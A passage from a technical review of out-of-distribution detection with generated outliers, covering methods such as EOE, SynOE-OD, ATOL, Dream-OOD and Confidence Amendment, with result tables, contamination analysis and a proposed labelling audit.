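| DROID | blends and unrelated questions | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

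*F1 for unknown requests in percent, averaged over the three shares of known intents, higher is better; values from Rashwan and colleagues.*

The outliers alone cannot explain DROID's advantage, because the older (K+1)-way method used the same two kinds of outliers and did worse than DA-ADB, which learns a boundary around each intent without using any. The encoders also made a large difference. With 25% of the BANKING77 intents known, replacing the encoder adapted to requests with a general one lowered F1 from 95.6% to 89.8% for unknown requests and from 90.8% to 65.6% for known ones.

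The F1 values for unknown requests are also high partly because unknown requests are common in the tests. When 25% of CLINC-150's intents are known, 80% of the test requests are unknown. A system that rejected every request would have an F1 of 89% for unknown requests, although it would be useless for known ones. DROID's F1 for unknown requests in that test was 98.6%.

When Rashwan and colleagues varied the number of outliers from 10 to 1,000 of each kind, the gains levelled off at a few hundred. On BANKING77 with all the labelled examples, going from 100 to 500 of each raised F1 for unknown requests by 1.4 to 4.2 points. With only a fifth of the labelled examples, the same increase lowered F1 for known requests by 2.8 to 6.5 points, so adding outliers can do harm when labels are scarce. The researchers say the blends tightened the boundaries around known intents, but they increased both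 kinds of outlier together, so these experiments do not separate the effect of the blends from that of the other kind.

### Class names for an image-text model

A language model can also help detect unfamiliar pictures by supplying only the names of outlier classes. CLIP, which matches images with text, can compare a photograph with any list of names. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called EOE, which adds the generated names to the list of known classes.

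They asked GPT-3.5 for categories that look similar to the known ones, with a different prompt for each kind of test:

- For near-OOD tests, they asked for three similar-looking categories per known class.
- For far-OOD tests, they had the model group the known classes into broad categories, then list 500 unrelated classes that look like those categories.
- For fine-grained tests, they asked for 500 other members of the same category, such as further bird species.

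The near-OOD tests excluded generated names that exactly matched a known class. One of them also excluded names more than 85% similar to a known name, because too many ID pictures would otherwise match an outlier name.

For each picture, EOE applies the softmax to CLIP's similarity values for all the names, which gives each name i a probability p_i. The score is

S = max_{known} p_i − 0.25 × max_{outlier} p_i,

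and a low value points to an OOD picture. If the best known name had a probability of 0.30 and the best outlier name had 0.50, the score would be 0.175. With probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10, it would be 0.675.

The generated names do not have to include an outlier's true class. In one test, CLIP matched pictures of steam locomotives to the generated name "submarine". No known class was a closer match, so EOE could flag the pictures even though "steam locomotive" was not among the generated names. Names chosen without regard to visual similarity worked less well.

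| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | MCM, known names only | EOE | True outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 or ImageNet-20 | the other set, with similar objects | 11.2 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-1K | plants, scenes and textures | 42.8 | 30.1 | – |
| Half the classes of birds, cars, food or pets | the other half | 68.7 | 60.5 | 40.0 |

*Average FPR95 in percent, lower is better; values from Cao and colleagues.*

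EOE's largest gain was on ImageNet-1K, but it came from plants and scenes. On textures, FPR95 fell only from 57.9% to 57.5%. In the fine-grained tests, EOE's average FPR95 was only 3.6 points lower than the 64.1% from using CLIP's highest similarity value directly, and EOE did worse than this simpler score on cars.

The last column shows how much detection could improve with better names. For birds, FPR95 was still 61.2% with the true names of the unfamiliar species. CLIP evidently distinguishes the species poorly, and a better list of names would not fix that.

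EOE also relies on the language model having information about the classes. Cao and colleagues suggest first asking it whether it understands them, and using only the known class names if it answers no. A developer must also guess what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive in order to choose among the three prompts. When Cao and colleagues used the far-OOD prompt for every test, EOE still beat MCM in most cases.

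*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) starts with a much larger set of outlier names. It condenses their text embeddings into a small number of prototypes, generates some harder prototypes, and compares each test image with them.

### Inserting objects into a street

An object detector has to learn where an unfamiliar object is, so a name alone is not enough to train it. The feature vectors from VOS do not teach location, because they only train the detector to classify boxes it already draws. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) insert objects into street photographs and train the detector to find them. Their method, SynOE-OD, has four steps.

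The first step was to ask ChatGPT to "give a list of objects that are unusual for a street scene". It returned 90 entries, including penguins, sofas, tyres and cardboard.

Stable Diffusion then paints an object from the list into a photograph. It either replaces a known object, such as a car, or fills a random patch of empty road. It works on an enlarged crop around the chosen place, so the new object blends in with its surroundings.

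The third step checks the result, because Stable Diffusion sometimes paints nothing recognisable or replaces a car with another car. SynOE-OD uses Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that finds objects named in a text prompt. If the detector finds the requested penguin, SynOE-OD keeps the penguin and uses the detector's tighter box. If the detector finds a car where a car used to be, SynOE-OD restores the original picture and label. If the detector finds nothing, SynOE-OD discards the box.

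In 1,307 of 9,952 replacements (13%), a car was replaced with another car. Checking only whether the box contains an object would miss this mistake. But the check in SynOE-OD favours objects that Grounding DINO can already recognise, so it may discard the strangest ones.

In the last step, Ilyas and colleagues train an existing detector on the altered photographs, with one additional class for all unfamiliar objects. The main training set consists of 10,702 street photographs from the NuImages collection. These contain 82,197 labelled known objects in seven classes and 15,604 generated outliers. The researchers also altered 2,975 images from Cityscapes and 2,000 from Berkeley DeepDrive.

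### Results on real obstacles

FPR95 does not suit these tests, because known and unfamiliar objects appear in the same picture and a detector may miss an object entirely. Ilyas and colleagues instead use average precision (AP), which is similar to the AUPR. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is large enough. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. AP is averaged over required overlaps from 50% to 95%, so it rewards accurate boxes as well as finding the object.

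| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-vocabulary detector, no outlier training | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| SynOE-OD with DINO-DETR, small network | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| SynOE-OD with DINO-DETR, large network | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| SynOE-OD with Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

*AP in percent, higher is better; values from Ilyas and colleagues, with training images from NuImages and Cityscapes.*

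All three versions of SynOE-OD beat the open-vocabulary detector on every test, although the smallest gain is only 0.3 points. The paper's headline results of 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2% come from two different versions. The results may be slightly inflated, because Ilyas and colleagues compared training settings on some of the same benchmarks.

RoadAnomaly remained difficult. Its pictures come from the web and have different viewpoints from a car's camera. Some show dense groups such as flocks of sheep, while the training pictures had at most three outliers each.

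Ilyas and colleagues trained VOS and SynOE-OD on NuImages and counted the obstacles each one found. On RoadObstacle, VOS found 16 of 557, while SynOE-OD found 474 but also drew 471 false boxes. A detector trained only on known objects found 142. VOS found so few largely because this test measures whether a detector can locate unfamiliar objects, which VOS does not train it to do.

SynOE-OD also made the detector slightly worse at finding known objects. Average AP over the seven known classes fell from 40.8% to 38.8%, with the largest losses for bicycles and trailers. These classes were already rare, and painting over some of their examples made them rarer. Buses were also rare, but SynOE-OD had not replaced any of them, and their AP fell by only 0.7 points.

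### Boxes, labels and variety

Accurate boxes mattered far more than the number of outliers. AP on RoadObstacle was 46.9% with the refined boxes but 1.3% with the original boxes of the replaced objects. An original box can be much too large for the new object. For example, a penguin 40 pixels wide and 80 high fills only 16% of the 200-by-100 box of the car it replaces. A detector that learned to draw boxes that large would fail even the 50% overlap requirement.

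Correct labels also helped. Restoring the "car" label to cars that Stable Diffusion had repainted raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Unlabelled outliers did harm because training treated them as background. When Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 outliers unlabelled, AP on RoadAnomaly dropped by 6.0 points for DINO-DETR and 9.2 points for Grounding DINO, leaving both at about 20%.

Real objects could cause the same problem. Ilyas and colleagues excluded traffic cones and barriers from the known classes. If these objects stayed in the training pictures without labels, the detector learned to ignore them. But ChatGPT's list includes pylons, so the detector would then have learned to flag generated cones and overlook real ones.

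A quarter of the outliers gave most of the benefit. AP on RoadObstacle rose from 12.0% with no outliers to 46.4% with a quarter of them and 48.7% with all of them. AP for known objects fell by 0.4 points with a quarter of the outliers and by 1.7 points with the full set.

Twenty of the 90 entries on ChatGPT's list also occur in the test sets, which could have inflated the results. Removing them lowered DINO-DETR's AP by at most 1.5 points, while removing 20 other entries lowered it by at most 0.5 points. For Grounding DINO on LostAndFound, another set of road obstacles, AP fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the overlapping entries and to 25.1% without the other 20. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from reduced variety, and test overlap explains little of SynOE-OD's success.

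### The work that remains

SynOE-OD generates and labels outliers automatically, but it starts from street photographs in which the known objects already have boxes. This adds no work for a developer who needs those boxes to train an ordinary detector anyway. Placing objects on empty road also requires a mask of the road in each picture. A developer without masks could still replace known objects, and Ilyas and colleagues did only this with Cityscapes and Berkeley DeepDrive.

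Someone also has to decide which objects count as unfamiliar. A language model can suggest a list, but it has no information about the detector's classes unless the developer includes them in the prompt. The list for SynOE-OD includes dogs and cats, which are common in streets but outside the seven known classes. A detector with an animal class would need a different list.

Finally, Ilyas and colleagues reviewed some of the automatic labels by hand to estimate their quality. They do not report how many they checked, how long it took or how many mistakes they found.

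## Do generated outliers avoid contamination?

Generators are designed to produce outliers where ID data are rare, so their output should contain no ID examples to remove. But they sometimes produce ID examples anyway. In 13% of the replacements for SynOE-OD, Stable Diffusion painted a car over a car. A checking model could catch that mistake because cars are easy to recognise. But researchers most want outliers at the edge of a known class, which are much harder to check.

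### Closeness and purity

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that have to withstand adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that make a detector mistake a known object for an unfamiliar one or the reverse. Mirzaei and colleagues replaced the Tiny ImageNet outliers used to train two existing methods with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. CIFAR-10 detectors then became notably worse at recognising CIFAR-100 pictures as unfamiliar, especially under attack. They attribute this to the substitutes' distance from the ID data, although the substitutes were also less varied.

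Mirzaei and colleagues support the argument with a simple model in which ID examples, training outliers and test outliers each follow a Gaussian with the same spread. The best classifier for the training data puts its boundary halfway between the ID examples and the training outliers. They prove that errors increase as the training outliers move farther from the ID examples than the test outliers are. Their theorem does not cover training outliers closer than the test outliers, but the same boundary rule gives the errors in that case too. The table shows the errors in one dimension, without attacks, for test outliers centred three standard deviations from the ID mean.

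| Distance of training outliers | Overlap with ID data | ID examples rejected | Test outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 13% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.6% | 31% |

*Calculated values; distances in standard deviations, and overlap is the area that the two curves share.*

Distant outliers contain almost no ID examples but leave a loose boundary, while very close ones make the classifier reject many ID examples. The total error is lowest when the training outliers are as far from the ID data as the test outliers are, but the developer doesn't know that distance in advance. Even at that distance, the ID and outlier distributions overlap by 13%.

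Dream-OOD's largest noise setting produced far-OOD images of little use, and Du and colleagues also report that blending the embeddings of two class names will "easily generate images that are still ID". Blending two dog breeds, for example, might produce a picture of either breed. Yet training on such blends gave an FPR95 of 43.4% on CIFAR-100, only 3.1 points worse than Dream-OOD and far better than MSP without outliers. A good detection result is therefore weak evidence that none of the outliers were ID.

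Du and colleagues also use almost the same procedure to make extra ID images. This version, Dream-ID, starts from features in dense regions instead of boundary features, adds less noise and labels each image with its original class. The extra images raised classification accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.3% to 88.5%, so most of them probably showed the right class. Dream-OOD and Dream-ID differ mainly in the starting points and the amount of noise, and neither setting has a clear threshold at which an image stops showing its original class.

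GOOD mixes pictures from many step sizes instead of choosing one. Gao and colleagues do this because outliers too close to the ID data may be indistinguishable from them. However, the mixture still includes any ID pictures that the smallest steps produce.

### When a strange hen is still a hen

Whether some of these pictures count as contamination depends on how one defines the known classes. Many of GOOD's altered hens keep the overall structure of a hen. Bitterwolf and colleagues' audits excluded any picture with a known object in it, and many of the altered hens would probably be ID under that rule.

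GOOD also changes the style of pictures on purpose, but a picture of a hen in an unusual style is still ID if only new classes count as OOD. Training on that picture as an outlier could teach the classifier to reject unusual photographs of hens.

Mirzaei and colleagues' method, RODEO, has a similar ambiguity. It generates outliers from the names of related objects, such as "nail" for a screw detector, and from negative descriptions such as "broken screw". A broken screw is a proper outlier for a factory looking for defects, but not for a classifier that sorts hardware into screws and nails, because it is still a screw.

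### A method that expects mistakes

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, focus mainly on contamination, which they call mistaken OOD generation. It occurs when a generated outlier shows something from a known class, such as a horse. They attribute it to the lack of real OOD data. A GAN trained only on ID pictures tends to reproduce them, and the rules for selecting unusual results are error-prone.

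ATOL (Auxiliary Task-based OOD Learning) sets up an artificial detection task with its own "ID" and "OOD" pictures, rather than trying to make every generated picture OOD. It then ties the artificial ID pictures to the real ones.

A GAN turns a short random vector, called a latent vector, into a picture. ATOL places one Gaussian per known class at an arbitrary position in the space of latent vectors. Vectors where the density of these Gaussians exceeds a threshold produce the auxiliary ID pictures, and each picture gets the label of its Gaussian. All other vectors produce the auxiliary OOD pictures, so the two groups of vectors cannot overlap.

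Different vectors could still produce similar pictures, so ATOL also adjusts the generator to make distances between pictures correlate with distances between their latent vectors. The published formula for this correlation would divide by zero because it averages the differences between the distances and their mean. It presumably should average the squares of those differences.

The classifier then learns simultaneously to classify both real and auxiliary ID pictures, give uniform predictions for auxiliary OOD pictures, and place real and auxiliary ID pictures with the same label close together in feature space. An auxiliary ID picture labelled "horse" doesn't have to look like a horse. If the network treats auxiliary and real ID pictures alike and separates the auxiliary OOD pictures from the auxiliary ID pictures, it must also separate them from the real ID pictures.

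Zheng and colleagues formalise this with a definition of reliability. A generated outlier x is reliable for a feature map φ if

φ(x) ∉ supp(φ_# P_in),

which means that its features lie outside the region where the features of real ID pictures can fall. They prove that auxiliary outliers are reliable in the trained network's own feature space if the auxiliary groups do not overlap, the network separates them almost perfectly, and the features of auxiliary and real ID pictures have approximately the same distribution.

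These conditions cannot make an outlier harmless if it is indistinguishable from ID data. If an auxiliary outlier is identical to a real ID photograph of a horse, the network computes the same features for both. Alignment requires those features to lie inside the ID region, but the auxiliary task requires them to lie outside it. The proof therefore applies only if the network can distinguish the generated horse from a real one, perhaps by small flaws the generator leaves.

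### Results with and without the remedy

Removing parts of ATOL made detection much worse.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 33.5 | 71.3 |
| ATOL, latent groups may overlap | 87.6 | 92.9 |
| ATOL, no distance adjustment | 41.1 | 82.8 |
| ATOL, no alignment with real ID pictures | 22.3 | 74.2 |
| Full ATOL | 14.5 | 55.1 |

*Average FPR95 in percent, lower is better, with the largest logit as the score; values from Zheng and colleagues.*

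When the latent groups could overlap, the network had to learn contradictory answers for similar pictures, and it did far worse than when trained without outliers. On CIFAR-100, only the full method beat training without outliers.

ATOL also did better than five earlier GAN methods. Lee and colleagues' method had an FPR95 of 55.6% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100, both worse than training without outliers. On ImageNet, the five methods ranged from 72.5% to 85.5%, compared with 71.5% without outliers and 51.8% for ATOL. Zheng and colleagues attribute the earlier methods' poor ImageNet results to mistaken generation, but poor or repetitive images could also explain them, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

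Another of their experiments suggests that ATOL's success depends only partly on repairing contamination, and that its auxiliary task helps even when there is little to correct. They replaced the trained GAN with one whose parameters were random. Such a generator has never learned what a horse looks like, so its pictures should contain practically no known objects. ATOL still had an FPR95 of 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and 65.7% on CIFAR-100, better than all five earlier methods.

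Most of these tests used scenes, textures and digits. In a much harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, ATOL's FPR95 was 42.8%, compared with 45.6% for CSI, the best of three competitors.

### Keeping the farthest candidate

Other methods try to keep ID examples out of the outlier set. Dream-OOD keeps the candidate embedding farthest from the ID data. Because this rule only compares candidates with each other, it always keeps one, even if all of them would produce ordinary ID images.

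The rule helps more when distance closely tracks what the picture shows. Suppose half of the candidates would produce ID pictures, and the method draws ten at a time and keeps the farthest. If the farthest candidate were OOD whenever any of the ten was, only about 0.1% of the kept candidates would be ID, compared with half if distance were unrelated to content. The rule also cannot catch the mismatch that Doorenbos and colleagues describe, where an unusual embedding produces a picture of an ordinary hen.

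Karzanov and Detyniecki instead use fixed limits for GCOS, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances of held-out ID examples. About 4% of those examples therefore fall in the same range as the outliers, so distance alone cannot distinguish the outliers from the more unusual members of a class. The 4% is not a contamination rate, however, because GCOS moves in directions where real examples barely vary.

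### Asking the classifier

GOOD uses a classifier trained on the ID data to guide image generation, and BOOD, by Liao and colleagues, uses one to find the class boundary. To determine which inputs are unfamiliar, both methods rely partly on a classifier that does not yet recognise such inputs well.

Filtering with the classifier has the same drawbacks for generated outliers as for collected ones. Suppose a generator makes 800 OOD pictures and 200 ID ones, and the classifier has low confidence on 60% of the OOD pictures and 10% of the ID ones. Keeping only the low-confidence pictures gives the following result.

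| What the picture shows | Kept as an outlier | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Something unfamiliar | 480 | 320 |
| A known class | 20 | 180 |

*Hypothetical example.*

The filter reduces contamination from 20% to 4%. But it discards the 320 OOD pictures most useful for training, and the 20 remaining ID pictures show known objects that the classifier already struggles to recognise, such as hens seen from behind. Training on them as outliers would reinforce that weakness. If the developer then measured purity with the same classifier, it would count every kept picture as OOD, including those 20.

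Guiding a generator with the classifier's gradients adds another risk. Mirzaei and colleagues study adversarial attacks, in which an imperceptible change can make a known object look like an outlier to a detector. The guided generator could in principle find such a change and produce an ordinary hen with a high outlier score. GOOD makes this less likely by averaging the classifier's response over noisy copies of the picture and by continuing to remove noise after each change. GOOD's pictures have higher energy scores, but the guidance was meant to raise those scores, so they are still weak evidence that the pictures have stopped showing known classes.

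Whether an outlier is reliable under ATOL's definition also depends on the classifier. A classifier that is sensitive to the generator's flaws could place a generated horse outside the ID region. The picture would then count as a reliable outlier, even though a person would call it a horse. The same picture would be unreliable if the classifier were unaffected by those flaws.

A second classifier with a different design would be a more independent check, but it would probably share some of the first one's errors if both were trained on the same pictures.

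### Checks by an image-text model

RODEO brings in outside information through CLIP. It first finds words close in meaning to the name of a known class and drops those that are too similar. It then partly replaces an ID image with noise and removes the noise while CLIP guides the image towards one of the remaining words. Finally, it applies a threshold to the CLIP score to discard images that still appear to show the known class.

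CLIP's output doesn't depend on the classifier that RODEO trains. But RODEO uses CLIP both to steer the generator and to check the result, so a flaw in CLIP could lead the generator to produce a picture that passes the check without showing the intended object. Using a separate image-text model for the final check would reduce this risk.

Image-text models are also weakest where contamination is hardest to spot. In EOE's tests, CLIP distinguished bird species poorly even with the correct names, so it could hardly verify that a generated bird belongs to no known species. It would be much more useful for catching obvious contamination, such as cars among pictures that should show penguins.

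### Inspection by people

People can judge what a picture shows without relying on the classifier's features. In the main text of the Dream-OOD paper, Du and colleagues use inspection to show how outliers change with noise, but not to report how many are still in-distribution.

Checking the whole set by hand would bring back the labour that generation was meant to avoid. At ten seconds per picture, checking Dream-OOD's 100,000 outliers would take 278 hours, twice as long as checking the 50,000 collected images that worked well in the original OE experiments. GOOD's 23,000 pictures would take 64 hours. A developer could save time by having people check only the pictures on which several models disagree, but this would miss any errors the models share.

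### How often does it happen?

There are few measurements of how often generators produce ID images by mistake. Zheng and colleagues call this mistaken generation common in practice and show examples from CIFAR and ImageNet, but they do not measure its rate. They also mixed real ID images into real outliers and found that FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 35.7% to 64.2% as the ID share went from zero to 75%. They chose those shares, so the experiment does not show how much contamination a generator produces.

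Of these results, the 13% for SynOE-OD is the closest to a measured rate. It comes from an automatic detector, covers only cars painted over cars, and describes the pictures before correction. It cannot be applied to Dream-OOD or GOOD, which aim for the edges of known classes and might produce ID pictures much more often.

Auditing generated pictures would take fairly little work. The auditor would draw a random sample from the outlier set after all filtering and mix it with real ID images and collected outliers. Two people would label every picture without knowing its source, using written definitions of the known classes, and a third would settle disagreements. At ten seconds per picture, the first two labellers would need about four and a half hours in total to label 400 generated pictures and 400 others.

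| ID pictures among 400 outliers | Contamination rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–1.0% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.3–7.6% |
| 80 | 20% | 16.4–24.2% |

*Calculated with the Wilson method.*

The confidence interval covers only sampling error. Disagreement about ambiguous pictures could matter more, because a generator can produce something halfway between a hen and another bird. In the audits of collected test sets, at most 6.7% of any sample was unclear, but the share could be much higher among generated pictures. If labellers found 20 ID pictures and 60 unclear ones among 400, the contamination rate would be 5% if the unclear ones were counted as OOD and 20% if they were counted as ID, so the audit should report both figures.

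An overall rate could also hide a problem with particular classes. Dream-OOD makes 1,000 pictures for each of 100 classes, so a sample of 400 would include only about four per class. If all 1,000 pictures based on "hen" still showed hens, they would add just one percentage point to the overall rate but seriously harm that class. The auditor could check for this by sampling more pictures from classes on which the classifier lost accuracy after outlier training.

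Repeating the audit at several noise settings and training a classifier on each set would directly measure the trade-off between closeness and purity. For CIFAR classifiers, labellers would need to see both the full-size picture and the 32-by-32 version used in training, since shrinking might remove the detail that makes an animal unfamiliar.

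## Do generated outliers work as well as collected ones, and do they cost less?

Generated outliers could be worth using even if some are in-distribution pictures, as long as they train a better detector than collected photographs do or save enough work. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues compared collected outliers with ones generated by Lee and colleagues' GAN method.

### The 2018 comparison

One classifier was trained without outliers, and another was trained together with a GAN. The second was then fine-tuned on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images.

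| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 32.3 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| GAN outliers | 37.3 | 89.6 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| GAN outliers, then collected ones | 11.8 | 97.2 | 49.0 | 77.9 |

*Percent, with OOD as the positive class; values from Hendrycks and colleagues.*

Training with GAN-generated outliers raised AUROC slightly but made FPR95 worse on CIFAR-10, while training with collected photographs greatly improved both metrics. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that "real and diverse data is enough", whereas earlier researchers had assumed that training needed synthetic outliers or carefully chosen ones close to the in-distribution data.

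The network in the last row had already trained with the GAN, so its result does not show the effect of collected outliers alone. But OE without a GAN reached 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on CIFAR-100 in the main experiment, so the GAN probably contributed little. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune the GAN for each kind of test outlier, which made their test harder for it.

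In another of their experiments, giving difficult photographs more weight in training improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of noise and similar inputs. Most later generators are designed to produce outliers near the edge of the known classes. A set that contains only these borderline cases may therefore leave gaps that a varied collection would fill.

### A diffusion model against photographs

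Dream-OOD generates outliers with a diffusion model instead of a GAN. Its main results don't include a classifier trained on collected outliers, but Du and colleagues report one comparison between generated and collected outliers in an appendix. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, they used either 100,000 generated images or the 300K Random Images as outliers and kept the training configuration the same.

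Generated outliers did better than collected ones on FPR95 (40.3% against 54.3%, where lower is better) but slightly worse on AUROC (90.2% against 91.3%). The collected photographs must have worked better at some thresholds other than the one that FPR95 uses. Du and colleagues conclude that Dream-OOD can match or even outperform real outliers, which is fair for this one test.

However, 54.3% is a weak result for collected outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues reached 45.0% with the same image source, and Yao and colleagues reached 19.5% with ImageNet pictures. Newer generators also do better, with 19.5% for GOOD and 10.8% for NCIS. These experiments used different networks and test sets, so we cannot use them to rank the methods. But results for each kind of outlier vary so much that the choice of collection, loss or resizing may matter more than whether the pictures are generated.

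Dream-OOD's average also combines very different results on similar test sets. Its CIFAR-100 detector wrongly accepted 1.1% of the pictures in iSUN, 24.3% in LSUN and 70.9% in Places365, although all three contain photographs of scenes. GOOD, by Gao and colleagues, had an FPR95 of 0.07% on iSUN and 54.9% on Places365. A detector that relied on the pictures' content should have done similarly well on all three. The resizing traces that Doorenbos and colleagues found are one possible explanation.

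### A comparison against noise

*Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that its generated images beat three methods that normally use collected outliers. Its method, Confidence Amendment (CA), starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make an existing classifier more confident in a randomly chosen class. After 1,000 steps, the image resembles an ID example.

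CA then trains a second network on pictures from every stage. The target for a picture from step t combines the original classifier's prediction, weighted by (t/1000)^10, with a uniform prediction. The weight is only 0.001 at step 500 and 0.35 at step 900, so the second network learns low confidence for most of the sequence, including pictures that already fool the original classifier.

| Method | Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
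|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm | none | 95.3 | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| DivOE | supplied, apparently noise | 91.1 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| DOS | supplied, apparently noise | 92.2 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| GReg | supplied, apparently noise | 92.4 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| CA, using ID data | generated | 95.8 | 84.9 | 87.3 |

*Average AUROC in percent over eight test sets, higher is better; values from Zhao and colleagues, with the CA results from their main tables.*

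This comparison is unfair to the three competing methods. Zhao and colleagues gave them outliers from the distribution that CA uses for synthesis, which appears to mean random noise. DivOE alters real outliers to make them more varied, and DOS picks a varied subset of them, so neither can do much with noise. LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, beat all three on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. The comparison therefore does not show whether CA would work better than a good collection of photographs.

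CA's lead over LogitNorm on CIFAR-10 is also smaller than the 2.4% improvement the paper claims, since the paper's own averages differ by only half a percentage point. In the comparison with the three rivals, the paper lists 87.8% for CA on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, but its main results give 87.3% for that network and 87.8% for the larger ResNet-101.

CA's one clear practical advantage is that another version of it needs only the trained classifier, so a developer can use it when privacy rules prevent access to the original training data. OE needs those data as well as outliers. The classifier-only version of CA had an AUROC of 86.9% on ImageNet-1K, higher than LogitNorm's.

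### Similar and dissimilar unknowns

The comparison is clearer when near-OOD and far-OOD inputs are separated. Two papers tested CIFAR classifiers on the same six image collections, which OpenOOD v1.5 divides into two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets. Wan and colleagues used photographs from Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for OE. In *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, Gao, He and Pu (2024) tested Outlier Aware Learning (OAL), which trains on Stable Diffusion's compressed outliers without decoding them into pictures.

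| Known classes | Test inputs | Collected outliers, before → after | Generated outliers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near-OOD | 48.2 → 19.8 | 30.1 → 26.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | far-OOD | 31.7 → 13.1 | 23.9 → 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | near-OOD | 54.8 → 30.7 | 60.7 → 57.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | far-OOD | 58.7 → 54.8 | 56.5 → 48.1 |

*FPR95 in percent, lower is better, where "before" is MSP without outlier training; collected-outlier values from Wan and colleagues, generated-outlier values averaged from Gao, He and Pu.*

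The two papers started from different classifiers, so comparing their improvements is more informative than comparing their final values. Collected outliers lowered near-OOD errors by 24 to 28 points, and generated ones lowered them by three or four. The three-point gain on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance, because OAL's results on the two test sets involved varied by about three and eight points between runs. On far-OOD inputs, collected outliers helped more for CIFAR-10 and generated ones helped more for CIFAR-100.

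This is weaker evidence than an experiment with both kinds of outlier would be. OAL also changes the training loss and the detection score, so not all of its gains come from the outliers. The collected outliers had an advantage because they came from the same source as one of the near-OOD test sets, although they shared no classes with it. Still, the generated outliers did not help most with near-OOD inputs, although one would expect them to because they were generated at the edge of the known classes.

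The results for CA on ImageNet-1K are similar. Its average AUROC on the six far-OOD sets was 91.3%, two points above LogitNorm. On NINCO, the near-OOD set that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand, CA reached 81.8% and LogitNorm 81.7%. The version of CA without ID data reached 82.6%, so generated images improved AUROC there by less than one point.

The large benefit of photographs for near-OOD detection is also mostly limited to small images, since OE gained only about two points on ImageNet-200.

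### Detectors that use no outliers

A generator also has to beat detectors that need no outliers. On CIFAR-100, Gao, He and Pu report an average FPR95 of 51.3% for OAL and 52.4% for KNN, which measures an input's distance from its nearest ID neighbours in feature space. KNN had a slightly higher AUROC, so the two are practically tied. On CIFAR-10, OAL did better, at 17.9% against 21.5% for the best detector that used no outliers.

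Other generators did worse in the same experiments. On CIFAR-100, VOS had an FPR95 of 60.3%, worse than the 55.8% for the energy score without outlier training. NPOS had an FPR95 of 91.8% and an AUROC of 52.2%, barely above chance. Du and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 46.7% and an AUROC of 85.9% for NPOS on CIFAR-100. The test sets differed, but a gap this large is more likely due to the implementation or the settings.

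Differences between the starting classifiers can also make one generator look better than another. Gao, He and Pu say that OAL outperforms Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100 with very few generated outliers. OAL did have a lower FPR95 than Dream-OOD on house numbers.

| Experiment | Energy score, no outliers | With generated outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 84.9 | 58.8 |
| OAL | 38.5 | 42.3 |

*FPR95 in percent on house numbers, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data; values from Du and colleagues and Gao, He and Pu.*

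Dream-OOD greatly improved a weak detector, while OAL made a much better one slightly worse. The comparison between GOOD and Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100 also involves detectors with different starting points. Gao and colleagues list Dream-OOD's published FPR95 of 40.3% beside 19.5% for GOOD. Before outlier training, GOOD's classifier had an average FPR95 of 48.3%, while Dream-OOD's had about 80% with either MSP or the energy score.

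Generated pictures work particularly badly for detecting textures. With ImageNet-100 as the ID data, Dream-OOD, BOOD and NCIS had FPR95 values between 44.8% and 54.0% on textures, while KNN had 12.9%. GOOD reached 19.5%, but its detection score includes the same kind of distance that KNN uses, so its generated pictures may not have contributed much to this result.

A fairer test of these generators would also compare them with detectors built on web-scale models. On 100 ImageNet classes, the nearest-neighbour score that Tao and colleagues used with CLIP had an FPR95 of 17.9% without outliers. Dream-OOD, which trains a much smaller network, had 38.8%. The two sets of 100 classes may differ, and some of the gap comes from the size of the networks. But a developer who can run Stable Diffusion can usually run CLIP too, and using a large pretrained model as the detector may work better than using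 one to generate outliers.

### The computing time

Du and colleagues report that, on ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD took roughly 8.2 hours to learn its feature space, 10.1 hours to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 hours to train the final classifier.

| Method | Total time, hours | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no outliers | 8.2 | 41.2 |
| VOS, feature vectors | 8.2 | 49.0 |
| NPOS, feature vectors | 8.4 | 44.0 |
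| GAN, images | 13.4 | 85.4 |
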